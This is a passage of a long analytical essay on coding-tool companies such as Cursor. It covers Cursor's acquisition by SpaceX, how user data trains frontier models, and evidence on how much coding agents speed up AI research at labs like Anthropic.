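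A new method can speed up frontier research only if it reaches the labs, and neither the ARC Prize nor the METR comparison shows one passing from an independent tool company to a lab. In OpenAI's case, the knowledge passed from the lab to outsiders. OpenAI's engineers knew how the company had trained its models to use earlier reasoning, while outsiders can't read that reasoning and can only turn on the setting that preserves it. A lab can also train a model and its harness to fit each other, which leaves an independent company with less to teach the lab.

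Independent companies may still have influenced the labs through product design. Anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI could try Cursor and see which features programmers liked. The labs very likely learned something from this, but that isn't enough to estimate how much time it saved them.

A more efficient harness also affects the labs' income. ARC Prize found that Astra used 49 percent fewer tokens in total with the adapter, on the combinations of game and reasoning setting that it solved both with and without it. A tool company that cut its token use by that much would pay a lab about half as much for the same work, if the price per token stayed the same. But its users might then give the agent twice as many tasks, which would cancel the saving.

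### How competition developed

GitHub introduced Copilot in 2021, and Cursor followed in 2023. According to Asplund, by the end of 2024 Cursor's annualized revenue had grown from $1 million to $100 million in about a year. Anthropic supplied many of the models Cursor used, and Cursor was one of its biggest customers. In February 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Code and began competing with Cursor directly.

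VentureBeat reported that Claude Code's annualized revenue had reached nearly $400 million by August 2025. Asplund says Claude Code overtook Cursor late that year, helped by the November release of Opus 4.5, and reached $2.5 billion by February 2026. OpenAI's Codex reached $1 billion in January. Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority.

The order of events doesn't prove that each company forced the next one to act. Anthropic could see from its own sales that programmers were buying a lot of Claude through Cursor, and this may well have encouraged it to build a rival product. Asplund, an analyst, makes the stronger claim that Claude Code's success prompted OpenAI to launch Codex, but this is an interpretation, and both labs had other reasons to build coding agents.

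The labs built coding agents partly to speed up their own research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A lab with this plan needs a good coding agent whether or not Cursor exists. The independent tools probably led the labs to build coding agents sooner, perhaps by months, but are unlikely to be the reason they built them at all.

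### Did investment follow?

SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares. According to The Decoder, the purchase was meant to help xAI catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding. Cursor would get access to SpaceX's huge supply of chips, and xAI would get engineers after losing dozens of its own. SpaceX confirmed that the two companies were training a model together.

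Granda (2026), in *SpaceX x Cursor*, had called the original agreement an admission that xAI was far behind. He expected SpaceX to complete the purchase only if Cursor could use xAI's computers to train a coding model as good as the leading ones. The purchase is the strongest case of an independent tool company adding to competition at the frontier, because Cursor's staff built a product so successful that a struggling lab paid $60 billion for it.

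But the effect on the whole frontier could be much smaller than the effect on xAI, because the purchase didn't create the chips. By Granda's account, xAI had already spent $13 billion on chips and data centers in 2025. SpaceX can also rent out computing power it doesn't need. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. That monthly payment is more than Cursor would earn in a year at its April pace. If Cursor had never existed, some of the chips that now train its models might have been training or running Claude instead.

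### Do tool companies make it harder for labs to slow down?

Independent tools also affect competition by making it easy to change models. Cursor and Copilot both let users choose among models from several labs, and Granda considered this Cursor's greatest strength. If a lab's model falls behind, users can switch to another lab's model without learning a new product.

Labs have a strong incentive to keep releasing models. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie. Anthropic warned investors that it could improve more slowly than competitors without such safety measures because of the measures it takes. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company won't slow down alone, even though Amodei has asked the whole industry to slow down.

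Coding-tool companies add to the competitive pressure on frontier labs, but it's unclear by how much. In a survey of 150 technical leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by VentureBeat, 66 percent of businesses had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier instead of switching. Businesses that buy directly from a lab can also switch, and the labs watch one another closely, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be racing without independent coding tools.

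Competition can also leave the labs with less money for each unit of work. OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by 80 percent in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. Lower prices leave less money for training unless use grows enough to make up the difference, as it has so far at Anthropic. Pressure to release better models tends to speed up AI research while pressure on prices tends to slow it, and nobody has worked out the net effect.

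How much an employee adds to the competition between labs therefore depends heavily on when they worked in the industry. An early engineer at Cursor helped show that coding agents could be a huge business, before Claude Code and Codex existed. An engineer who joins a small independent company in late 2026 adds very little, because the labs already have the most popular tools and enough money to keep improving them. That would change if a lab later bought the company or the company began to train powerful models of its own.

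## What changes when a coding-tool company trains its own models?

Until October 2025, Cursor mainly sold access to other companies' models through its own editor. By August 2026, it was helping train a frontier lab's main model, and a Cursor engineer could have kept the same job title throughout.

### From code editor to frontier lab

Cursor began as a modified version of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*). Anthropic and OpenAI supplied its models, and once they began selling rival agents, Cursor had good reason to want a model of its own.

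Cursor released a model it had trained, Composer 1, on October 29, 2025. Simon Willison (2025), in *Composer*, found no way to use the model outside Cursor's product. Cursor trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. Cursor says it used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning for the next version, Composer 1.5.

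Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. 80,000 Hours thinks work after pretraining is less likely to speed up AI directly, so a worried Cursor engineer could still have taken some comfort at this point.

In March 2026, Cursor moved into pretraining as well with Composer 2, though it did not build a large model from scratch. According to Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, the company continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, an open model, on code-heavy data. It then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in realistic Cursor sessions, with the same harness and tools that customers use. After others reported that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot, which made Kimi K2.5, confirmed it in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

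Rush reports that better predictions in pretraining reliably led to a better agent after reinforcement learning, which gives a tool company a reason to do more pretraining. Reinforcement learning also raised both the model's average score and its best score out of several attempts. Rush thinks the model was learning new ways to solve problems, because training that only made it more consistent would have left its best score about the same. These are Cursor's own results, but they count against the idea that training after pretraining only refines abilities a model already has.

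Cursor had little computing power of its own. In April 2026 it agreed to work with SpaceX and gained access to Colossus, xAI's huge data center. The agreement let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. In June, SpaceX chose to buy Cursor. It completed the purchase on August 14, according to filings cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

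The two companies were training models together for months before that date, so employees of a company that was still independent were already helping to train a frontier lab's models. SpaceX said in June that the joint training had been going on for a few months, Fortune (2026) reported. The resulting model, Grok 4.5, came out in July (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), and Grok 4.6 followed on August 12, two days before the purchase closed.

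On November 30 SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build", the name it already used for its own coding agent. Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, is now senior vice president of AI software at SpaceX's AI business, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Reports of Cursor's annualized revenue at the time of the deal differ widely. Asplund had put it at $200 million in April 2025. A year later the investor Tunguz gave $2 billion, The Decoder reported $3 billion for the end of April 2026, and Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack* estimated $4 billion by May. Growth alone can't explain the gap, because even a company that grows twentyfold in a year grows by only about 28 percent a month on average. Tunguz's figure was probably out of date or the later ones were too high.

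### Did Cursor move the frontier or help one lab catch up?

The results in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) suggest that it mostly helped one lab catch up. (xAI now does business as SpaceXAI.) Grok 4.6 came first on CursorBench, a test that Cursor built and ran. On all five coding tests that other companies ran, it scored below Anthropic's Opus 5, which was already on sale.

| Coding test | Who ran it | Grok 4.6 | Opus 5 |
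|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | Cognition | 61.3% | 63.6% |
| DeepSWE | Datacurve | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| APEX-SWE | Mercor | 56.4% | 63.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Harbor | 26.0% | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | Abundant AI | 31.9% | 50.0% |

SpaceXAI also tests its models internally on work its engineers do, such as debugging large training runs and checking training data. Grok 4.3 scored 40.6 percent, Grok 4.5 scored 57.1 percent and Grok 4.6 scored 61.1 percent. The largest gain came with Grok 4.5, which Cursor helped to train. But that model was also reportedly three times as large as the one it replaced, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from Cursor. The test has only 29 tasks, and SpaceXAI ran it in its own harness, which may favor its own models.

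The joint work was aimed partly at AI research itself. SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.6 practice at speeding up kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on chips. In one trial, the company asked an early version to make Grok's chat service faster. In five hours, the model tried 297 changes and submitted seven, three of which now run in the live service. Together, those three let the service read text 3.1 percent faster and generate it 1.5 percent faster. These gains are small, but an engineer who improves a model like this is working on AI development much more directly than someone who improved Cursor's editor in 2024.

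Employees also work under the owner's approach to safety. Handyai reports in *Model Drop* that SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 without a model card, the document in which a lab usually reports its safety tests. SpaceXAI did publish one for Grok 4.6, but it says the card's main purpose is to describe the model's capabilities. People who joined Cursor in 2024 had no say in either decision.

### How users' edits become training data

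A coding tool can record what a programmer wanted, what the model proposed and what the programmer did in response. Text from the internet rarely contains this information, and a company can turn these records into training data.

1. The tool saves the programmer's instruction, the relevant code and the model's proposal.
2. It saves the response. The programmer may accept the proposal, change it or reject it. With an agent, the tool can also save which commands ran, whether the tests passed and whether the programmer later undid the work.
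3. The company removes records that its privacy terms protect, along with names, passwords and other identifying details. It also filters out duplicates and poor work.
4. It turns what is left into examples. Accepted code becomes something to imitate. When a programmer has changed the code, the two versions form a pair in which the programmer's version is the better one. A rejection counts against the proposal.
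5. The company trains a model on the examples.

The mathematics of the last step depends on the kind of example. To make the model imitate code y that was accepted in situation x, training reduces −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to that code in that situation. The model then becomes more likely to write similar code in similar situations. For a pair of versions A and B, the company can train a second model to give them scores r_A and r_B, so that the probability of a programmer preferring A is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). The coding model then learns to write code that gets a high score.

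A company can use rejections to train a model not to make suggestions that programmers are likely to reject. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an accepted suggestion scores 1 point, a rejected one scores −0.5, and making no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for a suggestion is p − 0.5(1 − p), or 1.5p − 0.5. That is above zero only when p is more than one third, so the model learns to hold back suggestions with a lower chance of acceptance.

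Acceptance is an imperfect sign of quality, because programmers accept code with faults they haven't noticed. Still, the records show how people use the tools. Rush complains that public coding tests use small codebases and overly detailed instructions, while real requests are often short and ambiguous.

SpaceXAI confirms in a model card footnote that Grok 4.6 received "supplemental training on anonymized Cursor workflow data" to improve its coding and its work as an agent. Musk had earlier written that "a lot of Cursor data" went into a model of the same size, with more to come. That model probably became Grok 4.5.

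It is less certain what that data contained. Aixploria's *Grok V9-Medium* describes records of developers accepting, rejecting and changing suggestions, which is plausible, but the article gives no evidence that SpaceXAI trained on them. SpaceXAI hasn't published how much Cursor data it used, or a comparison with a model trained without it. The company also had plenty of other training material. SpaceXAI's *Public summary of training content* (2026) puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, and the company used Grok 4.5 to generate many of the examples for Grok 4.6.

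According to handyai, a copy of Cursor's codebase ended up in Grok 4.5's training data by accident. This gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench, and Cursor withdrew the model's scores.

User data probably mattered more to xAI than it would have to the leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, which can gather similar records from Claude Code and Codex. More professionals use those tools than Cursor. Because a lab without a popular coding product can't gather such records itself, an engineer who improves how a tool records its users' work has the largest effect if the records go to a lab that is behind.

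### OpenAI's decision to leave Cursor

These records create a problem for companies that supply models. When a Cursor user picks one of OpenAI's models, the session record contains text that the model wrote. If Cursor's owner trains on that record, OpenAI has helped train a competitor's model.

On August 28, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed November 12 as the last day, the longest notice its contract allowed, and refused to supply new models, including GPT-6 Astra, in the meantime. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It also said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms.

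Truell replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of its traffic. Users could also get around much of the ban by paying OpenAI directly and connecting their account to Cursor for chat and agent work, according to Tom's Guide, although autocomplete and cloud agents wouldn't work that way. Anthropic, by contrast, promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, The Free Press Journal reported.

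OpenAI gave trust as its reason, but it also sells a competing product. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that access to models had become a way to compete, and predicted that companies would tie their models and harnesses more closely together.

The ban never took effect. On November 12 OpenAI extended Cursor's access without naming a new end date, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Grok Build will offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The agreement has stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. The mention of outputs suggests that training on them was part of the dispute, though neither company has published the terms.

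OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI.

So little traffic was at stake that neither the ban nor its reversal can have changed the pace of AI research much. The dispute matters more to staff as a sign of how others now see the company. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years while competing with it, but gave notice within weeks of a lab's owner buying Cursor.

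### Five tests for an employer

The Cursor case suggests five things for an employee to find out.

1. **Does the company pretrain models?** Building a harness affects AI research only through other people. Pretraining a large model is AI development. Continuing the pretraining of somebody else's model lies between them.
2. **Who owns it, or has the right to buy it?** A parent company that trains frontier models can use the staff, the product and the revenue for that purpose.
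3. **Where does user data go?** Data that reaches a lab can improve its models even if the tool company never trains one.
4. **Does it publish its methods?** Published methods help everyone, including labs that the employee would never agree to work for.
5. **Who are its largest customers?** A better tool speeds up frontier research most directly if frontier researchers use it.

Cursor's own answers changed a great deal in fifteen months.

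| Test | September 2025 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | no large models | continued pretraining of Kimi K2.5 | trains Grok models with SpaceXAI |
| Owner | independent | independent | SpaceX |
| User data | Cursor and its suppliers, depending on settings | the same | some has also gone into Grok |
| Methods | occasional posts | detailed technical report | outlines of how it trains Grok |
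| Customers | mostly professional programmers | the same | the same |

The customer test changed least and is the hardest to apply from outside the company. Aixploria lists OpenAI among the companies whose developers use Cursor, but doesn't report how many do or whether they work on models. An employee can often learn more by asking a colleague in sales.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) covers the whole training process, and Rush's summary mentions custom programs for Nvidia's newest chips and a system that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments. Frontier labs already do this kind of work, so they may have learned little from the report. Smaller developers probably learned more, which spreads capability without necessarily advancing the frontier.

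### How other companies compare

Cognition's position is the closest to Cursor's in early 2026. It is independent and sells mainly to businesses, but it trains its own coding model, SWE-1.7. That model is behind the frontier even on Cognition's own test, FrontierCode, where it scored 54.3 percent, about ten points below the best result. Staff there should find out whether the next version will involve pretraining.

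Cognition also helps labs by testing their models. For SpaceXAI, it tested Grok 4.6 on FrontierCode, which measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept an AI-written change. Labs can use a good test to find their models' weaknesses, so an engineer who builds one at a tool company may contribute to frontier development without training a model. But the test also gives the public better information.

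Some of Cognition's staff came from Windsurf, a rival code editor. In July 2025 Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and Cognition bought the rest of the company days later. Colleagues who had worked on the same product ended up split between a frontier lab and a tool company.

Replit is the least worrying of the four because it is independent, its agent relies mainly on the labs' models, and many of its customers are beginners or businesses that want simple applications. It pretrained and published a code model in 2023, but that model had about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with about 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.6. The pretraining test should therefore take the size of the model into account.

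GitHub Copilot runs mostly on models from the labs, and its customers come from across the software industry. But GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which trains large models of its own and owns a big stake in OpenAI. Someone on the Copilot team is therefore a step or two from frontier training, closer than someone at Replit but further than someone working on Grok Build. How close depends on whether Microsoft's model teams use what the company learns from Copilot.

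How Cognition, Replit and GitHub use a customer's data can depend on the customer's plan and settings. Companies change these terms, so staff should read the current version and ask which teams can train on the data.

Some of the tests matter more than others. Employees of a company that trains frontier models, or is owned by one that does, should judge their job as they would a job at a lab, even if they only work on the editor. For an independent company, how its data is used and its plans for pretraining are the best evidence of where it is heading.

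### When the answers change

An employee may get little warning. At Cursor, the clearest sign was the April agreement that gave SpaceX the right to buy the company. An employee who waited until the purchase closed, almost four months later, would have reconsidered only after two Grok releases.

Politics can also change the answers. In November 2026 a report by two US House committees said that Cursor would look into phasing out Chinese open models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Tool companies like these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading ones. The committees saw no American open model that could match them on price and performance. A company that gave them up might have to rely more on an American lab, pretrain its own model or sell itself to a company that can. Cursor already has Grok, but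 any of these choices would bring an independent company's staff closer to frontier development.

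## How much do coding tools speed up AI research?

Coding agents now write much of the code at Anthropic and probably at other frontier labs, but nobody knows exactly how much sooner better models arrive as a result. The best experiments cover ordinary programming, and the best evidence about AI research comes from one lab, Anthropic, which kept most of it secret. That evidence suggests that AI now speeds up Anthropic's research considerably, but mainly through Anthropic's own models, so independent tool companies contribute much less.

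### Trials with experienced programmers

The most careful experiment found that AI tools slowed people down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each one. When it was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

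Researchers at METR found that tasks took 19 percent longer on average when programmers could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of nearly 40 percent.

The slowdown result is out of date. It comes from early-2025 tools and from people who knew their projects extremely well, most of whom had never used Cursor. The gap between people's perceived and actual speed still matters, because many of the later figures are people's estimates of their own speed.

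In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4 percent for the 47 newcomers. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the true change could be anywhere from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning programmers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the newcomers.

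METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some programmers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part chose not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, puts the speedup between 5 and 25 percent depending on the context, but no reanalysis can include the tasks that people never submitted.

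### More code than finished software

Records of everyday use show a much larger effect on the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Commits, the sets of changes a programmer saves to a project, rose by 40 percent with autocomplete, by 140 percent once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180 percent once they had agents that work on their own.

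Much less of this reached users. The same developers started only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but app use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues think the cause is that people still have to do some of the steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. If AI effort A and human effort H both start at 1 and count equally, the standard formula for output at this elasticity is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling A raises output by 21 percent, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26 percent unless people do more as well. The equal weights are made up, but similar weights give the same pattern.

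Reviewing code is one of those human steps. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers a company that had imposed a "2x mandate" on its developers. AI came to write about 90 percent of its pull requests, which are proposed code changes that somebody normally reviews before they are merged. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 number while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

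The company coped by letting more code through without human review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Quality doesn't seem to have collapsed, because the number of pull requests that undo earlier changes grew more slowly than the total. But if some of the human reviews it skipped would have caught real mistakes, part of the gain in speed came from dropping safety checks.

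AI developers show a similar trend in their public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations and reports less human review as signs of automation increase. By the end of the study, 17 percent of pull requests contained signs that AI had written some of the code. The real share could be much higher, since AI-written code doesn't always leave such signs.

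### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic's own figures are much higher. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) reports that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of Claude Code, and that each person produces about eight times as much code as before. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its AI research work, with people supervising. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that this was the share in August 2026, up from almost zero earlier in the year.

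All these figures are self-reported. The amount of code is a poor measure of the pace of research, for the same reason that the number of commits is a poor measure of releases. The share of research that Claude leads is more relevant, but the quarter it leads could be the easiest part of the work.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

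METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its wording and the lack of detail in its questions. In May, METR (2026) published its own survey of technical workers, which shows how much the wording matters. People said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial.

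### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

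METR tracked the models with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, this number has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

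80,000 Hours points out that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. That timing is consistent with coding tools causing the acceleration, but METR thinks other causes played a large part at first. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures and attributed this to models trained to reason before they answer. Labs can therefore speed up by finding a better way to train models, whatever tools their engineers use.

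The estimated speedup also depends on how the test scores are interpreted. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is also about 1.4 times when it includes models from every developer. Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to the tests. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so messier work may not have sped up as much.

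METR gives more weight to other evidence, most of which Anthropic removed from the public version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

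Anthropic has since moved towards METR's view. In August it said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the level at which it had promised stronger security and monitoring. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says in its latest filing for its share sale that it has now passed that level. This change supports METR's view, because passing the level commits Anthropic to costly precautions. For now, a speedup of 1.4 to 2 times seems the most reasonable estimate for Anthropic. It would be a mistake to apply that estimate to the other labs without similar evidence.

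### Why twice the coding speed isn't twice the research speed

An AI researcher chooses a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, waits for chips to run it, studies the results and decides what to try next. A faster coding tool mainly shortens the time spent writing code. If coding takes a share f of research time and a tool makes coding s times as fast, research becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast.

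If coding takes 40 percent of research time and a tool doubles coding speed, research runs 1/(0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25 times as fast. But without that tool, researchers would use the next-best one. If the next-best tool makes coding 1.9 times as fast, research runs 1.234 times as fast, and the better tool adds only about 1.3 percent. Work that takes a year with the next-best tool would take about five days less with the better one.

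The result changes with the assumptions. All the numbers in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Share of research time spent coding | Coding speed with this tool | Coding speed with the next-best tool | What this tool adds to research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 times | 1.9 times | 1.3% |
| 40% | 2 times | no other tool exists | 25% |
| 80% | 2 times | 1.9 times | 3.5% |
| 40% | 10 times | 9.5 times | 0.3% |

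A tool matters most when researchers have no alternative. Its effect also shrinks as coding gets faster, because coding then takes up a smaller share of total research time. The better tool is about 5 percent faster than its rival in both the first and last rows, but in the last row this adds only a quarter as much to research speed.

By the same formula, if coding takes 40 percent of researchers' time, even instant coding makes research only 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as fast. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is slightly higher. If AI accounts for 80 percent of an increase from 1 to 1.9 in the pace of model improvement, AI alone has raised that pace to about 1.7 times. The comparison is rough, because the pace of model improvement isn't the same as the speed of research, but it suggests that coding takes more than 40 percent of researchers' time or, more likely, that AI now helps with other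 steps too.

Coding tools make code easier to write, so researchers can test ideas that they would once have dropped. One Anthropic researcher said that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The formula leaves out this gain because it is based on researchers doing the same work as before. But ten experiments need roughly ten times as many chips as one, and somebody has to judge the results. If the chips are already busy, the extra experiments have to wait.

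AI systems also seem better at the easier parts of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. METR ran a related test using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further one percent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. The Decoder reports that six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then started from an already highly optimized record from March 2026 and made only small contributions. Newer models may do better.

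### Can the acceleration feed itself?

If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, a small speedup now might grow. People often call this recursive self-improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions the process would keep accelerating even if labs stopped adding staff and computing power.

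Their model follows the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. On one simple measure, algorithms became 700 times as efficient between 2019 and 2026. Three elasticities determine what happens next:

- a is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when existing algorithms become one percent better. It is usually below 1, because the easiest ideas go first.
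- b is the percentage change in that rate when AI becomes one percent more capable.
- c is the percentage change in AI's capability when algorithms become one percent better.

Progress accelerates on its own if a + b × c is greater than 1. With made-up values of a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the total is 0.8, so each round of improvement adds proportionally less and growth slows. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, b would be 1.2, the total would be 1.1, and growth would speed up.

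Coding tools affect how much each gain in AI capability raises the productivity of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, based on AI engineers' reports of their own gains, and think it has been rising. Over ten points, gains of 9 percent per point would multiply productivity by about 2.4, and gains of 15 percent by about 4.

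Both numbers are very uncertain. Two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" in a note that METR (2026) published in July, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, while the 15 and 9 percent figures imply only about 1.7 times.

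Delays in the loop also limit how fast growth can accelerate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the length of each cycle shrinks rapidly towards zero. Better coding tools can shorten the cycle, but training and testing a new model still take time.

These analyses all predate METR's November report, which makes the most confident scepticism harder to defend. METR found no clear shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next year, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. However, a doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself, because the company kept adding computing power throughout. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where he says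 that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Tools that make research 1.4 times as fast bring dangerous AI forward whether or not the loop sustains itself, so a coding-tool employee doesn't need to settle this argument. If the loop does sustain itself, early gains would matter more, as they do in the hyperbolic growth model.

### Which tools do the labs' researchers use?

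The evidence is indirect, but most of it suggests that labs rely on their own tools.

At Anthropic, output per person rose sharply after the company released Claude Code. Its staff can also use unreleased models, which no independent company can sell them. METR found three such models that finished training between July and October 2026, and staff reported their largest gains with the best internal model. Unless Anthropic connected its unreleased models to an outside harness, that harness would have to be much better than Claude Code to make up for using an older model.

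OpenAI's researchers probably work in a similar way. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents there rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. The chart doesn't name the agents. Willison guesses that the final jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, little of that spending can have gone through Cursor, because OpenAI hadn't yet released the model.

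Some people at the labs may still prefer an independent editor, and Aixploria's claim that OpenAI developers use Cursor could well be true. But a few users make little difference to a whole lab's speed. Suppose 5 percent of a lab's researchers use an independent tool that makes each of them 1.3 percent faster than the lab's own tool would. The lab's research then speeds up by about 0.07 percent, which saves less than six hours a year. There is no gain if the lab's own tool is just as good.

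SpaceXAI is the main exception, because it owns Grok Build (formerly Cursor) and can connect the tool to its newest models. Engineers who improve Grok Build may now be improving the main coding tool that the lab's own researchers use.

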